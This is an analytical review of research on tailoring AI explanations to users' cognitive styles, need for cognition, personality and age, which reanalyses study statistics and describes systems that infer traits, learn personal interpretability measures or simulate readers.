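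Rational and intuitive participants both scored highest on objective understanding with examples. The hypothesis predicts the opposite for rational people, and if the result held up, the lender should give everyone examples. But a pre-test this small had little chance of detecting that the two styles need different explanations. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 8 rational and 2 intuitive people see examples while 7 rational and 3 intuitive people see rules. The advantage of examples over rules would have to differ between the styles by about 41 points for the usual test to detect it. If one intuitive participant scored 40 points higher by chance, the average of a group of two would rise by 20.

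The full experiment had 210 participants, each of whom saw one type of explanation. Riefle and colleagues conclude that developers need to tailor explanations to users' cognitive styles. That would follow from a crossover, but not from every difference between the styles. The larger sample is an improvement, but a smaller one if intuitive people were again scarce. If the 210 divided as the 30 did, and there were again three kinds of explanation, about 16 intuitive people would have seen each kind. With the same variation in scores, the test could then detect a difference of about 16 points.

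### Visual people and mammograms

*Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems* (Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) tested the visual style on 249 people learning to recognise breast cancer in X-ray images. In each of ten rounds, participants saw one image with cancer and one without, both labelled, and then classified four new images without feedback. For 127 participants, the labelled images also had highlights over the regions that had most influenced an AI's prediction. These highlights are feature-based explanations in which the features are parts of a picture. The other 122 saw the labelled images without highlights.

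After the last round, participants rated ten statements about how visual they were. The researchers called those above the middle score visual and the rest non-visual. The table shows average accuracy over the ten rounds and, below it, the improvement between an initial six-image test and the final round. The two improvements for visual participants are derived from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

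| | Without highlights | With highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, visual | 80.2% | 81.4% | +1.1 points |
| Average accuracy, non-visual | 76.0% | 79.9% | +4.0 points |
| Improvement, visual | 19.2 points | 13.8 points | −5.4 points |
| Improvement, non-visual | 11.9 points | 19.2 points | +7.3 points |

Visual people gained less from visual highlights than non-visual people did on both measures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people learned best from material that matched their style. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that non-visual people struggle to find patterns in an image, so they benefit more from being shown where to look. If so, visual explanations make up for a weakness, and a lender that sent its charts to visual applicants would be giving them to the people who needed them least.

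The researchers predicted that visual people would outperform non-visual people when both had the highlights, and they report that the data confirmed this. But the significant difference (p = 0.013) comes from pooling participants with and without highlights. Among those with highlights, visual participants led by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The gap was clearer among those without highlights, at 4.3 points (p = 0.045).

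The lower half of the table shows a crossover in which visual people improved more without the highlights and non-visual people improved more with them. This is weak evidence for hiding the highlights from visual people. A single image counted for 17 percentage points in the opening test and 25 in the final round, so each person's measured improvement is noisy. The interaction is significant only at the lenient threshold of 0.1, and its plausible range runs from −26 points to slightly above zero. Style, highlights and their interaction together account for 1.4% of the variation in improvement, and a model would fit this well by chance about three times in ten. The crossover disappears when the measure is average accuracy, which draws on forty images per person.

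Spitzer and colleagues repeated their analysis twenty times, each time on a random 90% of participants. The interaction stayed about the same size, so it did not depend on a handful of people. But the subsets overlap so heavily that this consistency is only weak evidence of what would happen with a new sample.

The experiment also measured how well people learned to read mammograms, not how well they understood the AI. Participants did not know that an AI had produced the highlights. The researchers used only images that the AI had classified correctly and whose highlights matched doctors' marks. In ordinary use, some highlights would mark the wrong place, and these might most mislead the people who benefited most in the experiment.

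### Text or pictures of similar birds

A second experiment did include wrong explanations and compared text with pictures. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people, many of them birdwatchers, to identify the species in twelve photographs. Participants first answered alone, then answered again after seeing an AI's answer with an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of explanation, either a sentence describing features such as a yellow belly and a grey head or three photographs of similar birds.

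The AI identified six of the twelve birds correctly. Half of the explanations were wrong, both for the birds it got right and for those it got wrong. In a wrong explanation, the sentence did not fit the species the AI had named, or at least two of the three photographs showed a different species. At the end, everyone rated ten statements about verbal style and ten about visual style.

People with a more verbal style identified more birds correctly when the explanation was text, and less verbal people did better with the photographs (p = 0.044). This comes closest to the crossover that personalisation requires, and unlike the mammogram result, it concerns which explanation to give, not whether to give one. It held only for the verbal scale. The researchers found no detectable interaction between visual style and the kind of explanation, although one would expect visual people to do better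 with the photographs.

The verbal result was also the only one of twelve results involving style with a p-value below 0.05. For each of three outcomes, Spitzer and colleagues tested whether visual style and verbal style each changed the effect of the kind of explanation and the effect of its correctness. If style made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the twelve p-values would fall below 0.05 about 46% of the time. The outcomes overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different, but a single p-value of 0.044 among twelve tests is weak evidence.

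Even if the interaction is real, the difference between words and pictures may not have caused it. The sentences listed features and the photographs showed similar cases, so the experiment varied the type of explanation (feature-based or example-based) along with the format. Verbal people might prefer any explanation with explicit reasons, including a labelled drawing. The researchers advise against directly comparing feature-based and example-based explanations because they contain different information.

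Wrong explanations seemed to hurt verbal people most. Among those who read text, the verbal group got 63.5% of the birds right when the explanations were correct and 51.0% when they were wrong, a drop of 12.5 points. The visual group dropped 6 points, from 50.0% to 44.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that verbal people rely more on text and so lose more accuracy when it is wrong. If so, a lender that matched explanations to cognitive style would risk giving each applicant the kind of error she is most likely to believe.

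However, most of that drop existed before anyone saw an explanation. Working alone, the verbal group identified 43.8% of the birds that would later come with a correct sentence and 35.4% of those that would come with a wrong one, so the second set was harder for them. The AI's help raised their scores by 19.8 points on the first set and 15.6 on the second, so the wrong explanations can account for about 4 of the 12.5 points. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 16 verbal and 14 visual people. The verbal group was the most affected by wrong photographs as well, which suggests that they may pay more attention to explanations of any kind.

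By the same percentages, about four in ten participants scored low on both scales and so belonged to neither group. Others scored high on both. A rule such as "text for verbal people, pictures for visual people" can't be applied to any of them. The researchers also divided people at the middle score, so the cutoffs depended on who was in the sample. An applicant who counts as verbal among birdwatchers might count as non-verbal among lawyers, even though her habits haven't changed.

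### Is it style or skill?

Cognitive style could explain why visual people do better on mammograms, but so could skill. People who are good at spotting patterns in images may well describe themselves as visual. The two experiments do not separate style from skill. Spitzer and colleagues describe people with a verbal style as processing text better, which is a skill even if the questionnaire labels it a style, and one of their research questions refers to visual and verbal "cognitive abilities".

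Effort is another possible explanation. In the mammogram study, visual people without highlights spent longer looking at the labelled images than non-visual people did (p = 0.027). They may have learned more because they found the images interesting and so studied them for longer. Participants in both experiments also answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had enjoyed the images, or felt they were good at them, might have rated themselves as more visual than they would have before the task.

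The bird experiment gives some reason to doubt that the visual scale measures general skill with images, because people with higher visual scores did not identify more birds with the AI's help. They switched to the AI's answer more often when they had been wrong and it was right, but they also gave up a right answer more often when the AI was wrong. A general tendency to defer to the AI would explain both results. Spitzer and colleagues instead attribute the switches to right answers to visual people's better judgment of the AI's advice in a visual task, but better judgment would not also have led them to follow more of its mistakes.

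A lender that only wants to choose the right explanation may not need to know whether style or skill causes the difference. Suppose everyone scores 70 on a test of understanding when the explanation is text. When it is a chart, people who are good at reading charts score 80, and people who are bad at it score 60. This crossover comes entirely from skill, but the lender should still give charts to the first group and text to the second, as it would if the cause were style.

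If skill with charts determines who understands them, a two-minute test in which applicants read values off a chart should sort them better than asking whether they think in pictures. Asking may even sort them wrongly, since people do not always best understand the form they prefer. Weak chart readers can also do better with practice or a better chart. If the lender redesigned its chart so that they scored 75 with it, the chart would be best for everyone, and the lender would no longer need to match explanations to applicants.

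### The precedent of learning styles

The ten-statement scales in both experiments come from "Verbal and visual learning styles", a 1988 educational psychology article by Kirby, Moore and Schofield. Researchers who ask whether visual people need visual explanations are therefore applying an old question about visual learners to AI models. Teachers and psychologists have already debated that question. In education, Pashler and colleagues found virtually no evidence of the crossover that this idea requires.

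The 2022 pre-test on customers did not find the required crossover, because examples came out best for both styles. The mammogram experiment could not have shown that visual and non-visual people need different explanations, because it offered only one kind. The bird experiment used the kind of design that Pashler and colleagues asked for and did find a crossover, but nobody has repeated it yet.

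There are reasons to expect explanations to differ from school lessons. Pupils have weeks to adapt to a method that doesn't suit them, whereas an applicant may look at her refusal for thirty seconds, so a small mismatch could affect her more. The education findings also concern how much people learn about a subject, and someone could learn equally well from two explanations but follow the AI's mistakes more readily with one of them. These are reasons to run the experiments, but they don't make up for the missing results. Citing Kozhevnikov's review, Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that critics find cognitive styles inconsistently defined, hard to measure reliably and weak at predicting behavior, and they recommend adding other measures of individual differences.

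A better experiment would present the same facts in words and in a picture. The lender could tell applicants "your income lowered your score by 2 points and your missed payments lowered it by 3", or show two bars of those lengths with the same labels. Each applicant would first fill in the style questionnaire and take short tests of reading and chart reading. She would then see some decisions explained in words and others in bars, and predict the model's output for new cases after each. If the questionnaire predicted which format worked better for each applicant, even when test scores were equal, style would matter apart from skill. If the test scores predicted this and the questionnaire didn't improve the prediction, the lender could drop the questionnaire.

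## Do need for cognition, personality and age predict who benefits?

The lender could ask applicants how much they enjoy thinking, or look up their age, instead of asking whether they think in words or pictures. Psychologists call enjoyment of thinking "need for cognition", and measure it by asking people how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. It is relevant to explanations because reading one takes effort.

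A link between a trait and understanding doesn't by itself show who benefits from an explanation. Suppose a lender tests applicants on its loan model after they study a SHAP chart, and those over 60 score 60 while those under 40 score 75. The older applicants understand the model less, but the chart may have helped them more, because without it they might have scored 30 and the younger ones 70. To find out who benefits, the lender would have to test some applicants from both age groups without the chart. To find out whether older applicants need a different explanation, it would have to try a second explanation on both groups.

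### Confidence in a playlist

In *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 people make two playlists of 15 songs each with a program that recommended music from Spotify. For one playlist, participants could click a "Why" button to see a bar chart comparing a song's tempo, energy and other attributes with the settings they had chosen. For the other, they got no explanations. After each playlist, they rated their agreement with several statements, including "I am confident about the playlist I have created."

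People low in need for cognition were more confident in the playlist they had made with explanations, while the quarter of participants who scored highest were more confident in the one they had made without them (p = 0.003 for the interaction). This is a crossover in confidence rather than understanding, and it concerns whether to explain at all. One participant high in need for cognition wrote that he now knew why the program suggested so many songs he disliked: "it is not my mistake, but an arbitrary algorithmic decision". He may have become less confident because he understood the program better. Participants also rated how well they understood the recommendations, and the researchers report no interaction with need for cognition for those ratings.

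This result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.003 would normally be. The researchers tested five traits against about ten outcomes, or about 50 possible interactions, and reported only this one. If no trait mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in seven chance of getting at least one p-value this low. The researchers did correct for multiple tests, but 0.003 is the uncorrected value for their test statistic. Correcting for all 50 tests could raise it to 0.16.

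In a 2020 follow-up, the same group found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived the explanations, as Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. The group suggested that the results differed because the follow-up always displayed the explanations, whereas people in the first study had to click to see them. That may be the reason, but the first result could also have been due to chance.

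A larger study with almost the same title, *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues, 2019), showed 291 people mock-up pages recommending either songs or digital cameras. Each person rated a page without explanations and a page with one of three kinds of explanation. One kind showed how well an item matched the person's stated preferences, another showed what people with similar tastes thought of it, and the third combined the two. Need for cognition changed how the explanations affected ratings for music (p = 0.009) but not for cameras (p = 0.65). The researchers suggest that an expensive purchase makes everyone think hard, including people who usually don't.

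The researchers did not test whether the effect differed between the two products, and a modest effect in both could easily reach significance in only one. The music result is also uncertain, because the figures reported with the test imply that the researchers treated each questionnaire score as a separate category and so estimated 33 interaction terms per outcome from only 147 people. A model with that many terms can fit irregular patterns unrelated to whether people are high or low in need for cognition.

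Even taken at face value, the music ratings give little reason to match explanations to people, because the low and high groups favored the same explanation on each measure. The explanation based on similar people scored highest for supporting a decision, and the one based on stated preferences scored highest for satisfaction with the chosen song.

### Making people think first

People who dislike effort can skip an explanation, so some designers make skipping harder with cognitive forcing functions. These features interrupt quick judgement, for instance by making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them with a simulated AI that helped people reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. According to Cau and Spano, people high in need for cognition generally performed better than people low in it, although they liked and trusted the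 forcing designs less than ordinary explanations. People low in need for cognition found the task more demanding and the system more complex.

Cau and Spano see this as a sign that forcing functions widen the gap between the two groups. If so, a lender that made every loan officer commit to a decision before seeing the score would mostly help the officers who enjoy thinking. To show this, a study would have to find a wider gap with forcing than with ordinary explanations, since those officers might do better with any design.

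It is unclear whether need for cognition matters only when a design forces people to think. Cau and Spano cite another nutrition study, by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people saw an explanation but no recommendation before they decided. Those high in need for cognition learned more. The study had no explicit forcing function, although withholding the recommendation also leaves people to think for themselves. In an experiment with hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition changed how explanations affected over-reliance, but they thought the mazes might have been too hard for the trait to make a difference.

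### Eight loan decisions

Cau and Spano's own experiment comes closest to the lender's situation. They had 288 people judge eight loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: three similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right about only five of the eight, to see whether people would follow its mistakes.

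In the study, participants who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77% of the time when it was wrong and 69% of the time when it was right. They made the correct decision in 52% of cases, but would have been correct in 62.5% if they had followed the AI every time.

Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with six statements and divided people at the middle score. Among those who saw explanations, the low and high groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the decisions about equally difficult (p = 0.47). The margin of error for accuracy makes a gap of more than about six percentage points unlikely, which is reasonable evidence that the groups performed alike on average. Both groups also said that the application details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the information about the AI. The researchers had expected people low in need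 for cognition to put the explanation last.

However, groups with equal averages across four kinds of explanation could still do best with different kinds. Cau and Spano do not report whether this happened, so their experiment cannot show whether a lender should match explanations to need for cognition.

The results are more informative about which explanation to give everyone than about who benefits. People rated the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts (p = 0.015), but the counterfactuals seemed to raise their odds of a correct decision by about half compared with the study's baseline. This effect narrowly missed the preset significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.0149). SHAP charts raised the odds by 40% (p = 0.035), and direct comparisons between the six groups found no significant differences.

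The researchers also analyzed the AI's correct recommendations and its mistakes separately. On the usual reading, their coefficients imply that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. Cau and Spano instead write that counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right, but the negative coefficient behind this claim only cancels out the gain found when the AI was wrong. If that gain is real, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance, and a lender would be wrong to drop them just because applicants found them difficult.

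Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition stops mattering when a task is complex and unfamiliar. The low accuracy gives this some support. If even people who enjoy thinking cannot work out who will repay, their extra effort cannot show up in the results, and easier applications might have separated the groups. The explanation for the cameras was different, that everyone supposedly thought hard because the purchase was expensive. Both explanations were proposed after a study found no difference, and nobody has yet tested them by varying only the difficulty of the task or only the price of the camera.

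### Working memory and the wish for an explanation

Someone willing to think hard may still lose track of a long explanation, because following it also requires working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. The refused applicant needs working memory to track her score from 7 to 5 to 2 on a waterfall chart.

Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues, in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI* (2025), measured working memory in 215 people recruited through a German university and a survey panel. Participants saw numbers appear one after another in a three-by-three grid, then recalled which number had been where. They also read about three AI systems and rated how important it was to understand each one's decisions, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 7.3 for detecting skin cancer, 7.6 for pricing car insurance and 6.2 for choosing posts on social media.

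The researchers had expected people with better working memory to want explanations more, but the correlations were all close to zero (−0.07 to 0.01). Participants also rated their own intellect, such as how imaginative they were and how well they handled abstract ideas. Those who rated themselves higher wanted an explanation slightly more for insurance (0.137) but not for the other two systems. A correlation this small could be due to chance, given that there were six.

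We can learn little from these results about who would understand an explanation, because nobody in the study saw one. A person with poor working memory may want an explanation as much as anyone but be unable to follow all of it. The researchers also excluded people with unusual memory scores, and those who remained did fairly well on the test, which makes any link with memory harder to detect.

The three ratings were positively correlated (0.31 to 0.45), so people who wanted an explanation from one system tended to want it from the others too. Some of this may reflect a habit of giving high ratings, but the correlations suggest that people differ fairly consistently in how much they want explanations, even though working memory doesn't predict these differences.

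### Personality and age

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo and colleagues examined whether age, gender, experience with AI and the Big Five personality traits were related to how well people understood an AI that labelled online comments toxic or non-toxic. The 149 participants had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 labelled comments as they could. For each comment, a LIME chart showed the ten words that had mattered most to the label. Participants then took a 15-point test of how the system worked.

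Only age and openness predicted understanding, both negatively. In the model that included personality, people scored about 0.55 points lower for every ten years of age (p = 0.005) and 0.47 points lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale (p = 0.026). Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) misreport the direction of the age result in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, where they cite the study as evidence that older people, though not the elderly, are better at reviewing and comprehending explanations.

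The age result may have nothing to do with explanations. The test included questions about the interface, such as how to add a word or change its weight, and older participants may have been less used to that kind of software. They may also have worked more slowly and seen fewer comments before time ran out. A lender that found a similar gap might help older applicants more by simplifying its web page than by writing a special explanation for them.

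The openness result is weaker. Nimmo and colleagues measured personality with a ten-item questionnaire, two items per trait, which they note is less reliable for openness. They also estimated 33 coefficients across their main analyses, so one or two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no trait mattered. Age would remain significant at a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001 in the model without personality), but openness would not. Conscientiousness had a slightly stronger simple correlation with understanding than openness did (−0.198 against −0.191), and it lost significance only when the researchers adjusted for age and the other traits.

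Some participants in Nimmo and colleagues' study understood the system much better than others, which casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that lay users may be more alike than different. The reported coefficients imply an average score of about 11 out of 15, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only 11% of this variation. Part of the rest must be noise in the test, but people can also differ a great deal in ways that a personality questionnaire doesn't measure.

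Khadar and colleagues tested these findings with better measures, including a 44-item personality questionnaire. Their sample also had 149 people, all with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning. Participants read census data about eight people and judged whether each earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a SHAP chart. The AI was right about four of the eight.

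The researchers first looked for straight-line relationships, in which more of a trait always goes with more (or less) of an outcome, and found very little. They then fitted models that allow curves and combinations of traits, and found several effects. Conscientiousness predicted how the AI's help changed people's confidence, along a curve that rose, dipped and rose slightly again. Neuroticism combined with hours of machine-learning experience predicted changes in trust (p = 0.003), and openness combined with experience predicted changes in confidence (p = 0.015).

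Khadar and colleagues find these results intuitive, since careful people might hesitate to report high confidence and careless ones might admit to low confidence. But a flexible curve can fit noise, and people can usually think of a reason for its shape afterwards. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not check it on new participants. Their model of trust accounted for 39.9% of the variation in the sample, but only 26% after adjustment for its complexity.

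The traits also mostly predicted feelings. One result was about decisions. People who scored higher on a short test of machine-learning knowledge were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, or to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. This is an effect of knowledge rather than personality, and it was linear, so it doesn't depend on the curves. Khadar and colleagues did not test how well people understood the model, so they could not confirm or overturn Nimmo and colleagues' findings on age and openness.

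Neither study could test whether different people need different explanations, because each gave everyone the same kind. Older participants who understood the LIME charts less well might have understood a rule or a counterfactual better, or even worse. The studies also do not show who benefits from an explanation. Nimmo and colleagues had no group without explanations, and Khadar and colleagues always presented the SHAP chart with the prediction, so either one could have changed people's answers. Conati and colleagues compared their tutoring program with and without explanations, so they could tell that conscientiousness changed the effect of explanations on learning.

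### Why the results conflict

Some of these findings only seem to conflict because the researchers measured different outcomes. For example, explanations could make people who dislike thinking more confident about a playlist without making them better at judging loans. But differences in how researchers measured things, and the small size of the studies, probably account for more of the disagreement.

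The length of the questionnaire matters because short ones are noisier. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If any two items about the same trait correlate at r, a questionnaire with k such items has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The ten-item questionnaire has two items per trait and the 44-item one has about nine. If items measuring the same trait have an average correlation of 0.35, the reliabilities of the two questionnaires are 0.52 and 0.83. Measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.25 between openness and understanding would appear as 0.18 with the short questionnaire and 0.23 with the long one. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 240 people with the short questionnaire and 150 with the long one. But short questionnaires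 cannot fully explain the lack of personality effects, because Khadar and colleagues used the long one and still found no linear effects.

Dividing people at the middle score causes other problems. The cutoff was 3.5 in Cau and Spano's loan experiment and 3.05 when Millecamp and colleagues plotted their music results, so someone who averages 3.3 would count as low in the first study and high in the second. The division also treats someone just above the cutoff the same as the highest scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, this loses about 36% of the information, equivalent to discarding that share of the participants. Cau and Spano repeated their analysis with the undivided scores and still found no difference, so the cutoff does not explain their result.

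Chance probably also explains part of the pattern. When several teams each test dozens of combinations and report the few that reach significance, they will tend to report different traits even if no trait matters. The published results roughly fit this explanation, since one study reports an effect of need for cognition, another of openness, and a third of neuroticism combined with experience.

The remaining problem is sample size. Suppose researchers show half of N people an explanation and the other half none, and half of each group is high in need for cognition. Individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. To find the average benefit of the explanation, the researchers compare two averages, each based on N/2 people. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays by chance, is

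√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To find out whether the benefit differs between people high and low in need for cognition, they need four averages, each based on only N/4 people. They work out the benefit in each group and subtract one from the other. The errors of all four averages add up, and the standard error becomes

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the difference in benefit between the groups is twice that of the average benefit. If the difference is also half the size of the average benefit, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably.

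For example, let σ be 20 points and suppose an explanation adds 12.5 points for people high in need for cognition and 7.5 for people low in it. The average benefit is 10 points and the difference between the groups is 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 125 people for the average benefit and about 2,000 for the difference. A study with 150 participants could easily show that the explanation works and still miss that it works better for some people.

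That difference would not justify personalising explanations, because both groups should get the explanation. Matching explanations to users requires a crossover, where each group does better with a different explanation, and the sixteen-fold figure does not apply to crossovers. If rules beat examples by 7 points in one group and lose by 3 in the other, the average advantage of rules is 2 points, but the difference between the groups is 10. In a crossover, the difference between the groups is always more than twice the average advantage, so it is at least as easy to detect.

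Detecting a crossover can still take a large study. If each group does 5 points better with its own explanation, the difference between the groups is again 10, and with the same σ the researchers need about 500 people. Cau and Spano had about 48 people per condition, or 96 for any two explanations. With 96, they could have reliably detected a crossover only if each group did about 11 points better with its own explanation. They chose their sample size to compare the six conditions, not to look for differences between people within them.

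Researchers need fewer participants if each person tries both explanations, because a person's general ability then affects both scores and largely cancels out. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the number of participants needed falls from 500 to about 125. The 2019 playlist experiment used this kind of design, which partly makes up for its small sample. However, it compared having an explanation with having none, and it asked people only how they felt about the result.

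## How can a system work out what a particular person will understand?

Even if a large enough study found that some applicants do best with rules and others with examples, the lender would still have to work out which kind of reader each new applicant is, usually before she has read any explanation. Researchers have tried four approaches, in which a system infers her traits, learns from her choices which models she finds interpretable, simulates how she would reason with each explanation, or lets her ask for what she needs.

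### Inferring traits

A system can infer a trait from questionnaire answers or a record of behaviour, such as clicks or eye movements. It turns these into a label, such as "high need for cognition", and looks up which explanation suits people with that label. This lookup requires a reliable crossover interaction, in which one explanation works better for people with the trait and another works better for people without it. Researchers have found few of these interactions.

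Many people don't want to fill in questionnaires, so Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2021), in *Classifeye*, tried to infer need for cognition, openness and musical sophistication (musical expertise) from people's gaze. Thirty people each spent about four and a half minutes making a five-song playlist with a program that explained its recommendations, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers cut each recording into ten pieces and described each piece with 26 numbers, such as how often the gaze jumped and how much of it fell on each part of the screen. They then trained five kinds of classifier to tell whether a person was in the upper or lower half of the group on each trait, and tested each person with a classifier trained on the other 29. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

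The best classifier for need for cognition was right 53% of the time using the first 30% of the recording, 58% using the first 60%, and 67% using the first 90%. For openness, the best classifier was right 66% of the time using the first 30%, but its accuracy dropped to 31% and 26% with more data. No classifier beat guessing for musical sophistication. Millecamp and colleagues conclude that these accuracies are too low for adapting explanations.

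The evidence is weaker than it looks from the best results. An accuracy of 67% means that 20 of 30 people were classified correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The researchers tried five classifiers on three lengths of recording for three traits, so a few results this good could arise by chance. They suggest that openness affects people's gaze mainly at the start of a task. That could explain a fall in accuracy to 50%, but not to 26%, which looks more like noise. The best result for need for cognition also came when people had almost finished the task. In the earlier lender example with two equal groups, matching at the average accuracy of 59% would add less than 2 points, compared with 10 for perfect matching.

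A system can also look for a temporary state instead of a lasting trait. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links five patterns of behaviour in conversations with language models to over-reliance, as a first step towards detecting it in real time. This is closer to what a lender needs, because if a loan officer behaves like people who copy the model's mistakes, the lender can ask her to decide before she sees the score, whatever her personality.

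### Learning a person's own measure

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, did without traits. Their system searches for formulas that predict well and that one particular user finds interpretable. It uses genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps the better formulas in a collection and makes new ones by recombining and altering them. Alongside this search, a small neural network, the estimator, learns to predict how interpretable the user would find each formula. Its inputs are six facts about the formula, including its length and the number of different variables. The loop works like this:

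```
train the estimator briefly on a general measure of interpretability
create 256 small random formulas

repeat for 50 generations (about 10 minutes):
    for each formula:
        measure its error on the data
        estimate how interpretable this user would find it
        record how uncertain that estimate is
    keep the formulas with the best mix of low error and interpretability
    make new formulas by recombining and altering them

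meanwhile, each time the user is ready:
    show her two formulas with very uncertain estimates
    ask which one is more interpretable
    adjust the estimator to fit her answer

return the formulas with the best trade-offs
```

The user only has to click on one of two formulas. Suppose the estimator scores the first 0.2 and the second 0.5, but she picks the first. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the rejected formula's score minus the chosen formula's score, here 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Training therefore raises the first score and lowers the second. To measure uncertainty, the system scores each formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off and checks how much the scores vary. Asking her about the formulas whose scores vary most makes better use of her time than asking about those whose scores are already clear.

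Sixty-one engineering students tried the system on data about house prices, credit approval or both. Virgolin and colleagues then compared how the students' estimators ranked about 9,000 formulas, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 is the difference expected from a random order. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed by about 0.25 from one based on formula length. The students therefore largely agreed with one another, and a measure learned from all of them might have served most of them well. Some pairs disagreed much more, but part of the disagreement may be noise, because the researchers do not report how much two sessions by the same student would differ.

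At the end, students chose between formulas from their own session and equally accurate ones from searches that had used a general measure. Among the more complex formulas, they preferred their own to those chosen for shortness by about 20% for house prices, but preferred the short ones by about 7% for credit approval. Among simpler formulas, the measure hardly mattered. Virgolin and colleagues call the overall gain marginal. It may not come from personalisation, because nobody compared a student's formulas with those from another student's session. The students also didn't know what the variables stood for, and their clicks recorded which formulas they preferred rather than whether they understood them.

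An earlier system learned from performance instead. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, first trained hundreds of decision trees that were all accurate enough. They then looked for the tree whose output people could predict fastest. Testing every tree on people would have taken too long, so a statistical model estimated the time for untested trees from the times for similar ones. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

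predicted time − uncertainty.

If one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8, subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted time gives 18 and 15. The researchers would test the second tree, because it could turn out to be much faster.

After ten rounds with a group of machine-learning researchers, response times had dropped on both datasets. The search found trees with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and trees with few features for the census data. A designer who had picked one of these measures in advance would have picked the wrong one for one of the datasets. However, the score counted only response time, so a tree that people read quickly but incorrectly would also have scored well.

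Lage and colleagues found the best tree for a group. To do the same for one applicant, the lender would have to ask her roughly 80 questions, because the search took ten rounds of eight questions each. In a pilot study with online workers, response times varied too much for the search to be worthwhile.

Both systems change the model itself, which limits who can use them. The lender cannot score each applicant with a different model that she finds easy to understand, because two people with the same record could then get different decisions. It could keep one scoring model and fit a separate model to imitate it for each reader, but the imitation would only approximate the original. These systems better suit an analyst choosing a model for her own use.

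### Simulating the reader

If a program reasoned about explanations as a given person does, a designer could try many explanations on the program and show the person only the best. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, built such a program, called CoXAM, for two kinds of global explanation. One is a set of weights, like the lender's formula, and the other is a decision tree, which they call rules. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while using both, and found seven strategies. In terms of the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments, these are:

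| Task | Explanation | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision | Weights | Works out roughly 8 − 6 and sees that it is too low |
| Predict the decision | Weights | Skips the arithmetic and goes by a feeling that missed payments count heavily |
| Predict the decision | Rules | Follows the tree from "two or more missed payments?" to "income below 55,000?" |
| Change the decision | Weights | Divides the missing 3 points by 2 to get 15,000 more income |
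| Change the decision | Weights | Raises the income until the total feels high enough |
| Change the decision | Rules | Moves the income just past the tree's threshold |
| Change the decision | Either | Repeats a change she made in an earlier case |

CoXAM combines these strategies with a model of memory. Each weight or branch of the tree has an activation, and the simulated reader can recall it only if the activation is above her threshold. Leaving out random noise and confusion between similar items, the activation is

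ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses),

where t is the number of seconds since each use. If she used a weight 4 and 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the activation is −0.36. If she used another weight only once, 100 seconds ago, its activation is −2.30. With a threshold of −1, she recalls the first and has forgotten the second.

She then picks the strategy with the highest value of

chance of being right − cost per second × seconds needed.

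Suppose careful arithmetic is right 90% of the time and takes 12 seconds, while going by feeling is right 80% of the time and takes 6. If we score each method by its accuracy minus 0.01 per second, arithmetic scores 0.78 and going by feeling scores 0.74. For someone in more of a hurry, we might subtract 0.02 per second, and then going by feeling scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.66.

The researchers fit CoXAM to a person by adjusting a few settings to make her actual answers as probable as possible. For predictions, the settings are her recall threshold, how much weight she gives to time spent, and how noisy her thinking is. For changing a decision, the noise setting is replaced by a margin, which is how far past the decision threshold she moves.

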